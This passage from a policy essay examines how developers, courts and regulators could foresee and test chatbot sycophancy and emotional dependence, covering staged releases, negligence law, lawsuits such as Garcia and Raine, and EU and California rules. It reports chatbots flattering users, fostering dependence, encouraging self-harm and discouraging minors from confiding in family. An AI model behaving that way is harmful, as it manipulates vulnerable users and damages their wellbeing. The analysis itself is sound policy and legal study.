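If the rate rises to 0.18%, about 86 more people in the test group will show signs of attachment than with the old model. Releasing the model to all 1.2 billion users would raise that number to 360,000. On these figures, the case for releasing it in stages is very strong.

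It still means that early users bear a risk so that the developer can learn about it. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues gave informed consent, and the researchers monitored their welfare throughout. Someone who opens an app and is given the new model usually has neither protection. The developer could reduce the risk by asking for volunteers, excluding minors and people who have shown signs of crisis, and deciding in advance what result would end the test. But volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and excluding vulnerable people removes those for whom the findings matter most. I can see ways to reduce this trade-off, but not to avoid it.

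Withdrawing the model also causes harm. *CoMPASS* cites a study that documented grief in an online community for people with AI partners when companies changed the model. Once a four-week stage shows that people have become attached, ending it will distress some of them. A developer can reduce this distress by warning people beforehand and phasing the model out.

A staged release also reveals only what the developer chooses to measure while the stage lasts. OpenAI took it as a good sign that users liked the April 2025 GPT-4o update, but users could also like a model more because they have grown more dependent on it. To detect dependence, a developer would need to run a stage for several weeks and ask users about their sleep, their friends and how they feel when they can't use the chatbot.

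### What a developer can learn in days

Some of the relevant evidence is in the model's replies, which a developer can collect quickly rather than over a month. *CoMPASS* simulates users who have withdrawn from other people and treat the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their lives, then checks whether the chatbot encourages this. The situations are deliberately extreme, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But a chatbot that encourages such a user to withdraw further is behaving badly, whatever one thinks of AI companionship in general.

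The table sets out roughly how long different kinds of evidence take to gather.

| Question | Shortest useful test |
|---|---|
| Does the model encourage users to depend on it or avoid other people? | Days, with simulated conversations |
| How relationship-seeking is it compared with the last version? | Days, with a fixed set of prompts |
| How often might the worst prompts bring out a bad reply? | Days, with repeated sampling and a forecast |
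| Do people like it at first? | Days, with a small group of users |
| Do they become distressed without it, or seek more AI companionship? | About four weeks, with random assignment |
| Do they see less of other people and feel worse? | Weeks for early effects, probably months or longer for lasting ones |

Slow trials can make quick tests more informative. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored how relationship-seeking the replies were. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a setting of $\lambda = 0.28$ in their trial, and scores had been rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Attachment in the trial peaked at $\lambda = 0.5$. A developer whose new model moves from 0.28 towards 0.5 therefore has reason to expect more attachment, even though the test takes a day and involves no users.

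Doctors similarly use blood pressure as a quick measure of the risk of a heart attack that may be years away. This works because long studies have established the connection in many kinds of patient. For chatbots, the evidence linking the quick test to emotional dependence comes from one month-long trial of one open model with adults in one country. Nobody knows whether the link holds for teenagers, voice assistants or people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a night. Developers could repeat the month-long trial every year or so, or whenever a product changes substantially, and use the quick test on every update in between.

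## What the law means by foreseeable harm

A developer may know from a quick test that people will grow attached to a chatbot, but not whether the attachment will hurt them. If a user is later harmed and sues, a court has to decide whether the developer should have expected the harm. American courts rely mainly on negligence law, which concerns careless conduct, and product liability law, which concerns defective products. Both vary from state to state.

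### Negligence, step by step

A plaintiff in a negligence case must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it. The plaintiff must also prove that the breach in fact caused an injury the law recognises, and that the link between the two was close enough, which lawyers call proximate cause. State courts consider foreseeability when they assess duty, breach and proximate cause (Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*).

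A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and can dismiss the case if there was none. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin ignore foreseeability at this step. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska start by presuming a duty. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, which gives defendants a better chance of early dismissal. A company that invites people to confide in its chatbot will struggle to argue that it owes them no duty of care.

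A developer's duty to strangers is less clear. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard knocked loose a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have foreseen danger to her. A user who becomes dependent on a model therefore has a stronger claim than a relative whom a deluded user attacks.

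The jury then decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, given how likely the harm was, how serious it would be and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ is the size of the loss.

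Suppose, with invented figures, that an update to a chatbot has a 5% chance of making users seriously dependent, which would cause $50 million of harm. A redesign would remove the danger but cost $5 million. That is more than the expected harm of $2.5 million, so on these figures alone the developer can reasonably go ahead without a redesign. Now suppose that a $200,000 test would flag 80% of harmful updates and 5% of harmless ones, or 8.75% of all updates. Testing every update and redesigning the flagged ones would cost about $640,000 per update and prevent $2 million of expected harm. Skipping the test is therefore negligent. If the test flags the update, the chance that it is harmful rises to 46% and the expected harm to $23 million, so releasing it unchanged would also be negligent.

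Juries don't do this calculation, and nobody has a good way to put a monetary value on dependence. Abungu also cites the legal scholar Gregory Keating, who rejects this kind of trade-off for physical harm and argues that people should prevent such harm as far as they reasonably can.

A defendant need not have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example about two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed people to the same dangers. For proximate cause, the injury must be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". In one New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which later fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The court found the death foreseeable, although nobody could have predicted that sequence of events.

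Abungu notes that a plaintiff can still lose if the chain of events was too unexpected, so the outcome depends heavily on how each side describes the harm. A plaintiff might say that an overly agreeable chatbot damaged the mental health of someone who relied on it. The developer might say that this user came to believe, over four months, that the chatbot was a trapped spirit, and quit a job to free it. By 2024 any developer could have foreseen damage to a dependent user's mental health, even if none could have foreseen this particular delusion. Because courts look at the general nature of the harm, the plaintiff probably has the better argument.

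Factual causation may be a bigger obstacle than foreseeability. The plaintiff must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 10% of lonely people would have had a breakdown within a year anyway, and heavy use of a flattering chatbot raises this to 15%. If $r_0$ is the risk without the chatbot and $r_1$ the risk with it, the share of breakdowns that the chatbot caused is

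$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1} = \frac{15\% - 10\%}{15\%} = \frac{1}{3}$$

These users would all lose on statistics alone, because the share exceeds half only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk. Individual evidence can change the result, which is one reason the complaints quote chat logs at length.

Dependence may not count as a legal injury. American courts restrict claims for purely emotional harm, so someone who has only drifted away from friends would probably recover no damages. The best-known private lawsuits involve deaths or severe delusions, with dependence as part of the explanation.

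### Defective designs

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. (Florida's Supreme Court held in 2015 that plaintiffs there can win without showing one.)

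Alternative designs for a chatbot that fosters dependence are easy to suggest. The developer could give users' ratings less weight in training, or make the model less relationship-seeking, as Kirk and colleagues did by adjusting a single setting. The simplest alternative may be the previous version of the model. OpenAI went back to one within days of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have provided a less flattering ChatGPT.

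The plaintiff must also show that the alternative would have reduced the harm, and the evidence for this is weaker. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a less warm model reduced attachment but made no measurable difference to emotional health over a month. A developer could also point to users who benefit from a warm manner.

### What a developer knew and what it should have known

Courts consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, and try to exclude hindsight. Internal messages, test results and complaints can prove that a developer knew of a danger, and published research helps to prove that it should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about asbestos, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which meant they had to keep up with research and test their products.

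By that standard, a chatbot developer in early 2025 should have known about the sycophancy studies of 2023 and 2024, even if no one on its staff had read them. It would not have been expected to know about emergent misalignment until researchers reported it that February. A developer also can't rely on having done what its rivals do, because, as Abungu points out, courts have found common industry practice too careless before.

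In December 2025, a large group of state Attorneys General (2025) also sent a letter to thirteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, warning that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy. They cited the paper by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. They asked the companies to test for harmful sycophancy before release, and to recall products if they could not stop dangerous outputs. The letter doesn't prove that any company broke the law, but a company that received it and then released a heavily flattering chatbot in 2026 could not plausibly claim to have been unaware of the problem.

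### Two proposals for unpredictable AI

Legal scholars disagree about what courts should do when a harm surprises everyone. Abungu imagines a hospital whose AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer argues that nobody could have anticipated this particular error. In a state like New York, that argument might end the case before it reached a jury.

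Abungu argues that developers choose unpredictability when they use complex neural networks for better performance, accepting that nobody can fully explain or predict the results. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices" and says a developer should not benefit from the opacity it chose. On this view, judges considering duty should treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a highly autonomous agent as foreseeable. The rules on breach and proximate cause would stay the same, so a careful developer could still win.

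In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane concentrates on missing information. Users can't foresee what an AI system will do, partly because they assume that if it talks like a person, it also thinks like one. In the 1960s, people were already confiding in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot. The paradox is that the system's creators could investigate its behaviour but have little incentive to. Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable and that AI is unsuitable for uses with a significant possibility of harm. A creator could rebut these presumptions with evidence, such as published tests of the model's behaviour and independent tests on a representative sample of real uses.

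Testing therefore plays a different role in each proposal. Under Abungu's, the developer owes an injured person a duty of care however much it tested, and the tests matter only when the jury considers whether the developer was careful. A developer escapes a presumption against it under Rane's proposal through testing and disclosure. Abungu's proposal is narrower, covering only personal injuries from highly autonomous agents in negligence cases. Rane's also addresses regulators and includes chatbots linked to suicides.

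Both proposals have weaknesses. Abungu suggests decision trees and shallow neural networks as more transparent options, but neither can hold a conversation, so a chatbot company would be choosing whether to offer a chatbot at all. Rewarding user approval in training is a much clearer example of a choice a developer should answer for. Abungu also discusses an objection from the scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that liability for unforeseeable harm can't make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability later in the case, and that injured people need a route to compensation.

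Rane's test on a representative sample of real uses is hard to run before a first release because nobody knows yet what those uses will be. Rane also overstates how secretive AI companies are by writing that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their models could go wrong. OpenAI's system cards, for example, include results on emotional reliance, although the company chooses what to report.

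Courts could handle emotional dependence without either reform, because that kind of harm is already familiar. The reforms would matter more for surprises like emergent misalignment.

### The lawsuits

Bereaved families filed the first lawsuits over chatbots, and state governments have since sued too. The claims below are allegations unless a court has ruled on them.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of the app's characters. To show that the company knew of the risk beforehand, Garcia alleged that its founders had developed the underlying technology at Google, which had considered it too dangerous to release. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's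 words as speech.

In May 2025 the judge let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, including claims of negligence and defective design. The design claims could cover how the app worked but not the ideas it expressed, and the judge was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. When deciding whether a case can proceed, judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the death was foreseeable. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider that question.

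In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT fostered their son's dependence and encouraged his suicide at 16. They say that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o and that its monitoring system had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. The flags are unusually direct evidence because they concern Raine himself, but the family would still have to show that an automatic flag counts as knowledge by the company.

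OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, and that the harm resulted from misuse and "unforeseeable use", among other things. The claim about foreseeability looks weak, because teenagers in distress were an obvious group of users and a company that forbids a use in its terms has evidently thought of it. OpenAI also said that Raine had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and the family may find this causation argument harder to answer.

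*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits. In one, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence. If Lines can prove this, foreseeability will hardly be in dispute, because a company can foresee the effects it intends its product to have. But affectionate messages from a chatbot, such as a promise to be there "forever and always", don't prove what its designers intended.

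States began suing AI chatbot companies in 2026. Kentucky's case against Character Technologies was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. Its complaint (Florida Attorney General, 2026) includes claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn, and describes ChatGPT as a product with "dangerous propensities". OpenAI had not yet responded when the Associated Press reported the case (PBS, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*). The attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into the company, according to Rinkerman (2026).

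Florida's evidence of prior knowledge varies in quality:

- In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. This is good evidence for the parts of the case about violence, but it has little to do with dependence.
- Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in one week in 2024 to launch it a day before a Google release, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this supports a claim that OpenAI failed to test properly. It doesn't show what the company knew about dependence.
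- The complaint quotes Altman's remarks that AI could end the world or design new pathogens. These are different kinds of harm, and foreseeing one of them doesn't mean foreseeing that a teenager will become attached to a chatbot.
- OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become overly supportive. But it did so in late April 2025, after Adam Raine's death, so the admission is stronger evidence about later harms than earlier ones.

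The sycophancy research, or the users' emails that reportedly reached Altman in March 2025, would be more relevant. Florida's alternative designs are also vague. The attorney general suggests more safety testing and a chatbot without the harmful features, but testing is a precaution rather than a design.

On 14 October 2026, eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposing vulnerable users to foreseeable harm, including unhealthy emotional dependence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged minors from confiding in their families. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits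 from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

The states point to OpenAI's design choices to show that it could foresee the harm. They argue that it made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that this gave the chatbot more influence over vulnerable people. They may also be able to use the December 2025 letter, which the attorneys general of at least four of these states signed.

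OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for different ages, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. This is mainly an argument that OpenAI was careful. It doesn't help show that the harm was unforeseeable, because a company that adds break reminders presumably expects some users to need them.

The states rely heavily on consumer protection law, which avoids some of the obstacles in negligence cases. A state can seek penalties for misleading safety claims without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular person's breakdown. In Florida, a business can owe up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the business "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The states have had success with similar claims against social media companies. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt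 kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the October suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so depression could qualify, but dependence without a diagnosis probably would not.

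Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding this. The preamble extends such use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. A developer would therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that it sold a general assistant and that a lonely teenager chose to use it as a confidant.

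Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn or gain new features after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Abungu wants American judges to take a similar view when they consider duty, but the directive applies it to the whole question of whether the product is defective. This provision could matter for a chatbot whose replies become more intimate as it stores more information about the user.

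A manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. "Objective" means the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, whatever the company's own staff knew. The defence has to hold for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which for a chatbot that runs on the company's servers could mean until the company withdraws it. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances.

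The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, which can be much easier than predicting it. For sycophancy, the defence would almost certainly fail, because public tests have existed since 2022. It would also be weak for emotional attachment, now that researchers have detected early signs of it in month-long trials. It would be stronger for a new and unexpected problem like emergent misalignment, but still open to challenge if a few ordinary questions would have exposed the problem.

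Developers may also argue that a chatbot's replies are information, which the preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing inaccurate health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A claimant could reply that the defect is in software that flatters everyone, not one bad piece of advice. The judge in *Garcia* similarly distinguished the design of an app from the ideas it expresses.

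### Why a developer might prefer not to test

If a developer tests for dependence and finds it, the developer has created evidence for future plaintiffs. Florida's complaint already uses documents that OpenAI published voluntarily, including its GPT-4 report and its first statement on sycophancy. A company's lawyers might conclude that it should run fewer tests, or at least publish less about them.

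The earlier example shows how strong this incentive can be. An update has a 5% chance of causing $50 million of harm, the test costs $200,000 and a redesign costs $5 million. Suppose that if harm occurs, a developer that did not test, or whose test missed the problem, has a 20% chance of having to pay for it, compared with 90% for a developer that saw a warning and released the update anyway.

| Developer's choice | Expected cost to the developer |
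|---|---|
| Don't test | $0.50 million |
| Test, and redesign flagged updates | $0.74 million |
| Test, and release flagged updates anyway | $2.10 million |
| Don't test, when courts penalise this (60% chance of paying) | $1.50 million |

In this example, not testing is the cheapest choice for the developer, although testing and redesigning would prevent $2 million of harm for about $640,000. If courts penalise the failure to test, testing becomes cheaper than not testing once a developer that did not test has about a 30% chance of having to pay.

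Existing law already gives developers reasons to test. The court in *Borel* recognised a duty to test, and Florida alleges that inadequate testing is itself a breach. Under a "should have known" standard, a developer can't avoid liability by refusing to investigate. In Europe, a company similarly can't rely on its own ignorance under the objective defence. Courts there can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, although a company that never ran a test has no results to disclose.

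A plaintiff may still have to prove what a missing test would have found. If the developer has kept the old model, somebody can test it for obvious flattery during the lawsuit. Testing for dependence could require a month-long study with thousands of people. Rane's presumptions would spare the plaintiff that task, because the developer would have to produce evidence that its model was safe.

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence stops a plaintiff from using a safety improvement that a company made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. The rule doesn't cover the results of tests that the company ran before the injury. Lawmakers could extend it to them, but then juries might never learn that a company had found a danger and released the product anyway.

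Rane more narrowly suggests a safe harbour, in some cases, for developers that go out of their way to disclose dangerous behaviour. This would favour a developer that reports a problem over one that hides it. But a developer could also seek protection by running an easy test, such as one without any emotional conversations. Lawmakers could make this harder by requiring independent testers and a sample of real uses, which Rane already proposes as a way to rebut the presumptions.

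## Release rules that take propensities into account

Regulators can set conditions for a model's release, whereas most lawsuits begin after somebody has been hurt. Rules in the EU, California and China now cover what chatbots tend to do as well as what they can do. These rules differ in what evidence they require, who has to produce it and when.

| Rule | Status | Evidence required | Who produces it | When |
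|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Systemic risks are acceptable | Developer | Before release, with later updates |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force since February 2025 | A system manipulates people in a way likely to cause significant harm | Enforcing authority | Usually after release |
| California AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | A chatbot is "not foreseeably capable" of listed behaviours | Operator | Before children get access |
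| California SB 243 | Signed in October 2025 | A protocol exists for suicidal content | Operator | Before users can chat, then yearly reports |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties start in July 2027 | Operator has assessed and reasonably reduced foreseeable risks to children | Operator, later also auditors | Before release |
| China's interim measures | In force since July 2026 | Service keeps within limits on behaviour | Provider | While the service operates |

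### How the EU Code treats propensities

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the most detailed rules. Its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3, according to a statement by its chairs on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. A company that signs the Code agrees to identify a model's systemic risks, analyse each one and release the model only if the risks are acceptable. The company normally sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, by the time of release, but it doesn't need the office's approval.

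Propensities come up at nearly every stage. The Code's list of propensities that can be sources of risk includes discriminatory bias and hallucination but not sycophancy. But the list is open-ended, and a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways" could cover sycophancy. The hypothetical update from earlier can illustrate how much propensities affect the outcome, since it flatters people far more than its predecessor but scores the same on every capability test.

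### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the Code, a company must do a full assessment before it first releases a model. It must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. One example the Code gives is further training that materially changes the model's propensities. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the update. This improves on company frameworks under which new tests happen mainly when capabilities change.

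The company still has to realise that the model's behaviour has changed or will change. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and a company with the same expectation today might see no reason for a new assessment. The change must also undermine the company's earlier case. If that case covered only weapons, hacking, loss of control and political manipulation, the company could argue that a more flattering model does not undermine it.

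Companies also have to run lighter tests at points they choose, such as a stage of training or an expansion of access. For flattery, it would be sensible to test whenever the reward signals change.

### Manipulation or mental health

The Code restricts the flattering update only if it contributes to a systemic risk. The two most likely candidates are harmful manipulation and harm to public mental health.

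Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code defines it as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The flattering update fits part of this definition well, because the chatbot reaches a large population, adapts to each user over many messages and may influence people without their noticing. But nobody planned the flattery, whereas "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that somebody has an aim.

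Signatories are supposed to interpret ambiguous wording in good faith, considering the likelihood and severity of harm. This favours including flattery. But each company writes its own risk scenarios, and a company that covered only election campaigns would not clearly be breaking the Code. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticises the manipulation category as too abstract and recommends naming concrete threats such as vote suppression. Concrete examples would help with flattery too, although a list of only election threats might make flattery easier to overlook.

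Public mental health describes the harm much better. The Code includes it among the examples that companies must draw on when they list possible risks. But a risk outside the four compulsory ones counts as systemic only if it

- is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models
- has a significant impact on the EU market
- can spread at scale through the products built on the model.

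A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly meet the conditions on impact and scale, but the condition on capabilities is harder to meet. Even small models can learn to flatter, and if a much weaker model could do the same harm, the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models.

The best reply is that advanced capabilities make flattery matter more. People tell a chatbot about their divorces because it responds to what they mean, keeps track of earlier conversations and gives good advice on other subjects. Its flattery therefore reaches more people and influences them more. It would also be odd for the Code to list public mental health if no such risk could qualify. This reading is plausible, but a company that would rather not assess dependence has a reasonable argument for leaving it out.

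### What the company has to test

For each risk on its list, the company first gathers information that doesn't depend on the particular model. The Code suggests reviewing published research, training data and past incidents, and interviewing people from vulnerable groups. The company must use this information to design its tests. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, a review of the research would have found the sycophancy studies. This part of the Code comes closest to a foreseeable-propensity trigger, although it requires the company to test the model and doesn't require it to hold the release.

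The tests must assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" gives the company some choice, but its methods must suit the risk. A test of persuasive skill alone would be a poor way to assess flattery. Testers must also do open-ended exploration of the model's behaviour, which might uncover a problem that nobody had predicted.

Other requirements suit propensities well. Testers must reproduce the expected conditions of use, including the software around the model, and the methods of people who might misuse it. They must also show that their results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. If people were likely to use the model for emotional support, a test set without emotional conversations would be hard to defend.

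The Code's suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days, including the time to design them and analyse the results. That is enough time to measure flattery but not dependence, because the conversations alone took four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A company can take longer, but the minimum gives it little reason to.

### Risk tiers based on capabilities

The company then uses systemic risk tiers, which are defined levels of risk, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Tiers are required for the four specified risks, including manipulation. They must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they "may additionally incorporate" propensities.

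How a company accounts for propensities can reverse its release decision. In the invented example below, the persuasion score is the share of people a model persuades when testers instruct it to. The flattery rate is how often the model's replies in emotional conversations are harmfully flattering.

| | Predecessor | Flattering update | Persuasive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion score | 40% | 40% | 70% |
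| Flattery rate | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Tier at persuasion ≥ 60% | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
| Tier at persuasion ≥ 60% and flattery ≥ 5% | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tier at persuasion ≥ 30% and flattery ≥ 5% | Not reached | Reached | Not reached |

All three tiers seem to fit the Code's wording. If a company adds a flattery condition to a high persuasion threshold, the tier becomes harder to reach, so taking propensities into account can weaken the rule. The tier with the low persuasion threshold applies to the flattering update, because almost any competent chatbot would meet that threshold and reaching the tier then depends on the flattery rate.

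Companies have more freedom with risks other than the four the Code specifies. If tiers don't suit such a risk, companies can use other criteria, such as a maximum flattery rate that applies regardless of capabilities. The Code therefore allows a better rule for public mental health than for manipulation, but also makes it easier to argue that the mental health risk isn't systemic.

When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the company must consider all the evidence it has gathered and allow a safety margin that reflects how accurate similar assessments have been. For a propensity, that margin may need to be large. OpenAI's forecast of emotional reliance for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of about three. To allow for an error of that size, a company with a limit of 30 cases per 100,000 replies would need a forecast below 10 per 100,000.

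The company can't release the model until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It must also act in advance if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the risk will soon become unacceptable. Suppose a model is within its flattery limit today, but the company plans to add a memory feature next month and expects this to push the model's rate of flattery over the limit. The company would have to address the problem before going ahead, for example by restricting the release or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

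The company only has to foresee breaches of its own criteria, so this rule covers foreseeable propensities only if the criteria do. If they mention only capabilities, the company can foresee a large increase in flattery and still release the model.

### The exemption for similar models

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company still does its own assessment, but it doesn't need independent evaluators for the risk in question. If the exemption covers every identified risk, the company can also update the AI Office less often.

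To qualify, a model must meet three conditions:

1. The company doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the risk to cause harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. The company knows of no difference, including in propensities, that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially higher.

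The flattering update would easily meet the benchmark condition if the benchmarks measured only capabilities. It might also meet the condition on new kinds of harm, since the old version flattered people too. The last condition is the strictest. A company that never measured flattery might not know of a difference in propensity, but a new reward for user approval, or unease among experienced testers like that reported before the GPT-4o release, could still give it reasonable grounds to believe that the risk had increased. The company must also allow a margin for missing information, which makes it harder to benefit from not measuring flattery.

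The exemption catches sudden changes better than gradual ones. A model that has been through the full process can serve as the reference for its successor. If each of eight updates increased the rate of flattery by 10%, which testers might not notice, the rate would more than double ($1.1^8 \approx 2.14$) even though each version was similar to the one before it. Keeping the same reference model for several years would reduce this problem.

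A model released before the Code was published can also be a reference if the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company that used a sycophantic model as its reference would therefore be treating that model's level of flattery as safe.

### Manipulation testing in 2026

Signatories must keep monitoring a model's propensities and effects after release. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback and supporting independent research. A signatory that learns its model was involved in serious harm to someone's mental health has 15 days to send the AI Office an initial report, or 10 days if someone died. A user's gradual dependence on a model will rarely lead to such a report, because there may be no single event to investigate.

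In July 2026 the AI Office showed signatories how analysis of real use can complement tests before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Such analysis is useful for assessing flattery, which depends heavily on who is talking to the model. The meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a riskier model because its competitors have released potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If companies could use them freely, any company could justify releasing a flattering chatbot on the grounds that its competitors had already done so.

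Among signatories, Google DeepMind has published the most thorough recent experiment on manipulation, but the threshold in its framework is still based on capability. OpenAI's framework has no defined tiers or risk estimates for manipulation, although the Code requires both for every specified risk. Companies have made more progress in measuring manipulation than in deciding what level of it should stop a release.

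### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems outright. Unlike the Code, it is binding, and it covers AI systems of any size, including a companion app built on a small model. It bans a system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
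- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the ban by distorting people's behaviour even if it didn't intend to. The word "purposefully" makes it less clear whether the ban covers sycophancy that a model picked up by accident. In non-binding guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training even if nobody intended it to. The Act's preamble is more lenient about distortion caused by outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control.

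The guidelines also cover general-purpose systems. Providers should not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way, and they should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against banned behaviour and misuse that they can reasonably foresee. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban just by pointing out that its system has many harmless uses.

The ban would apply most clearly if a chatbot used deceptive reassurance to persuade someone to stop taking essential medication, because the decision is identifiable and the danger is obvious. It applies less clearly to dependence. Someone who sees a little less of their friends each month may never make a decision that an authority could point to, and praise alone isn't necessarily a manipulative technique. The ban also doesn't require any particular test before release. An authority can act before harm occurs if harm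 is reasonably likely, but it first needs evidence of how the system behaves, and much of that evidence belongs to the developer.

### California's "not foreseeably capable" standard

California's legislature took a stricter approach in AB 1064, a vetoed bill that covered only children. It would have barred operators from offering a child a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. These included sexually explicit conversation, encouraging self-harm and "excessive sycophancy", according to *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the bill and its veto. A chatbot was excessively sycophantic under the bill if it put validating the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.

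The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* records that an earlier version also covered chatbots that could foreseeably cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment". The final list left this out and focused on what a chatbot does, which an operator can test much more quickly than whether children become attached.

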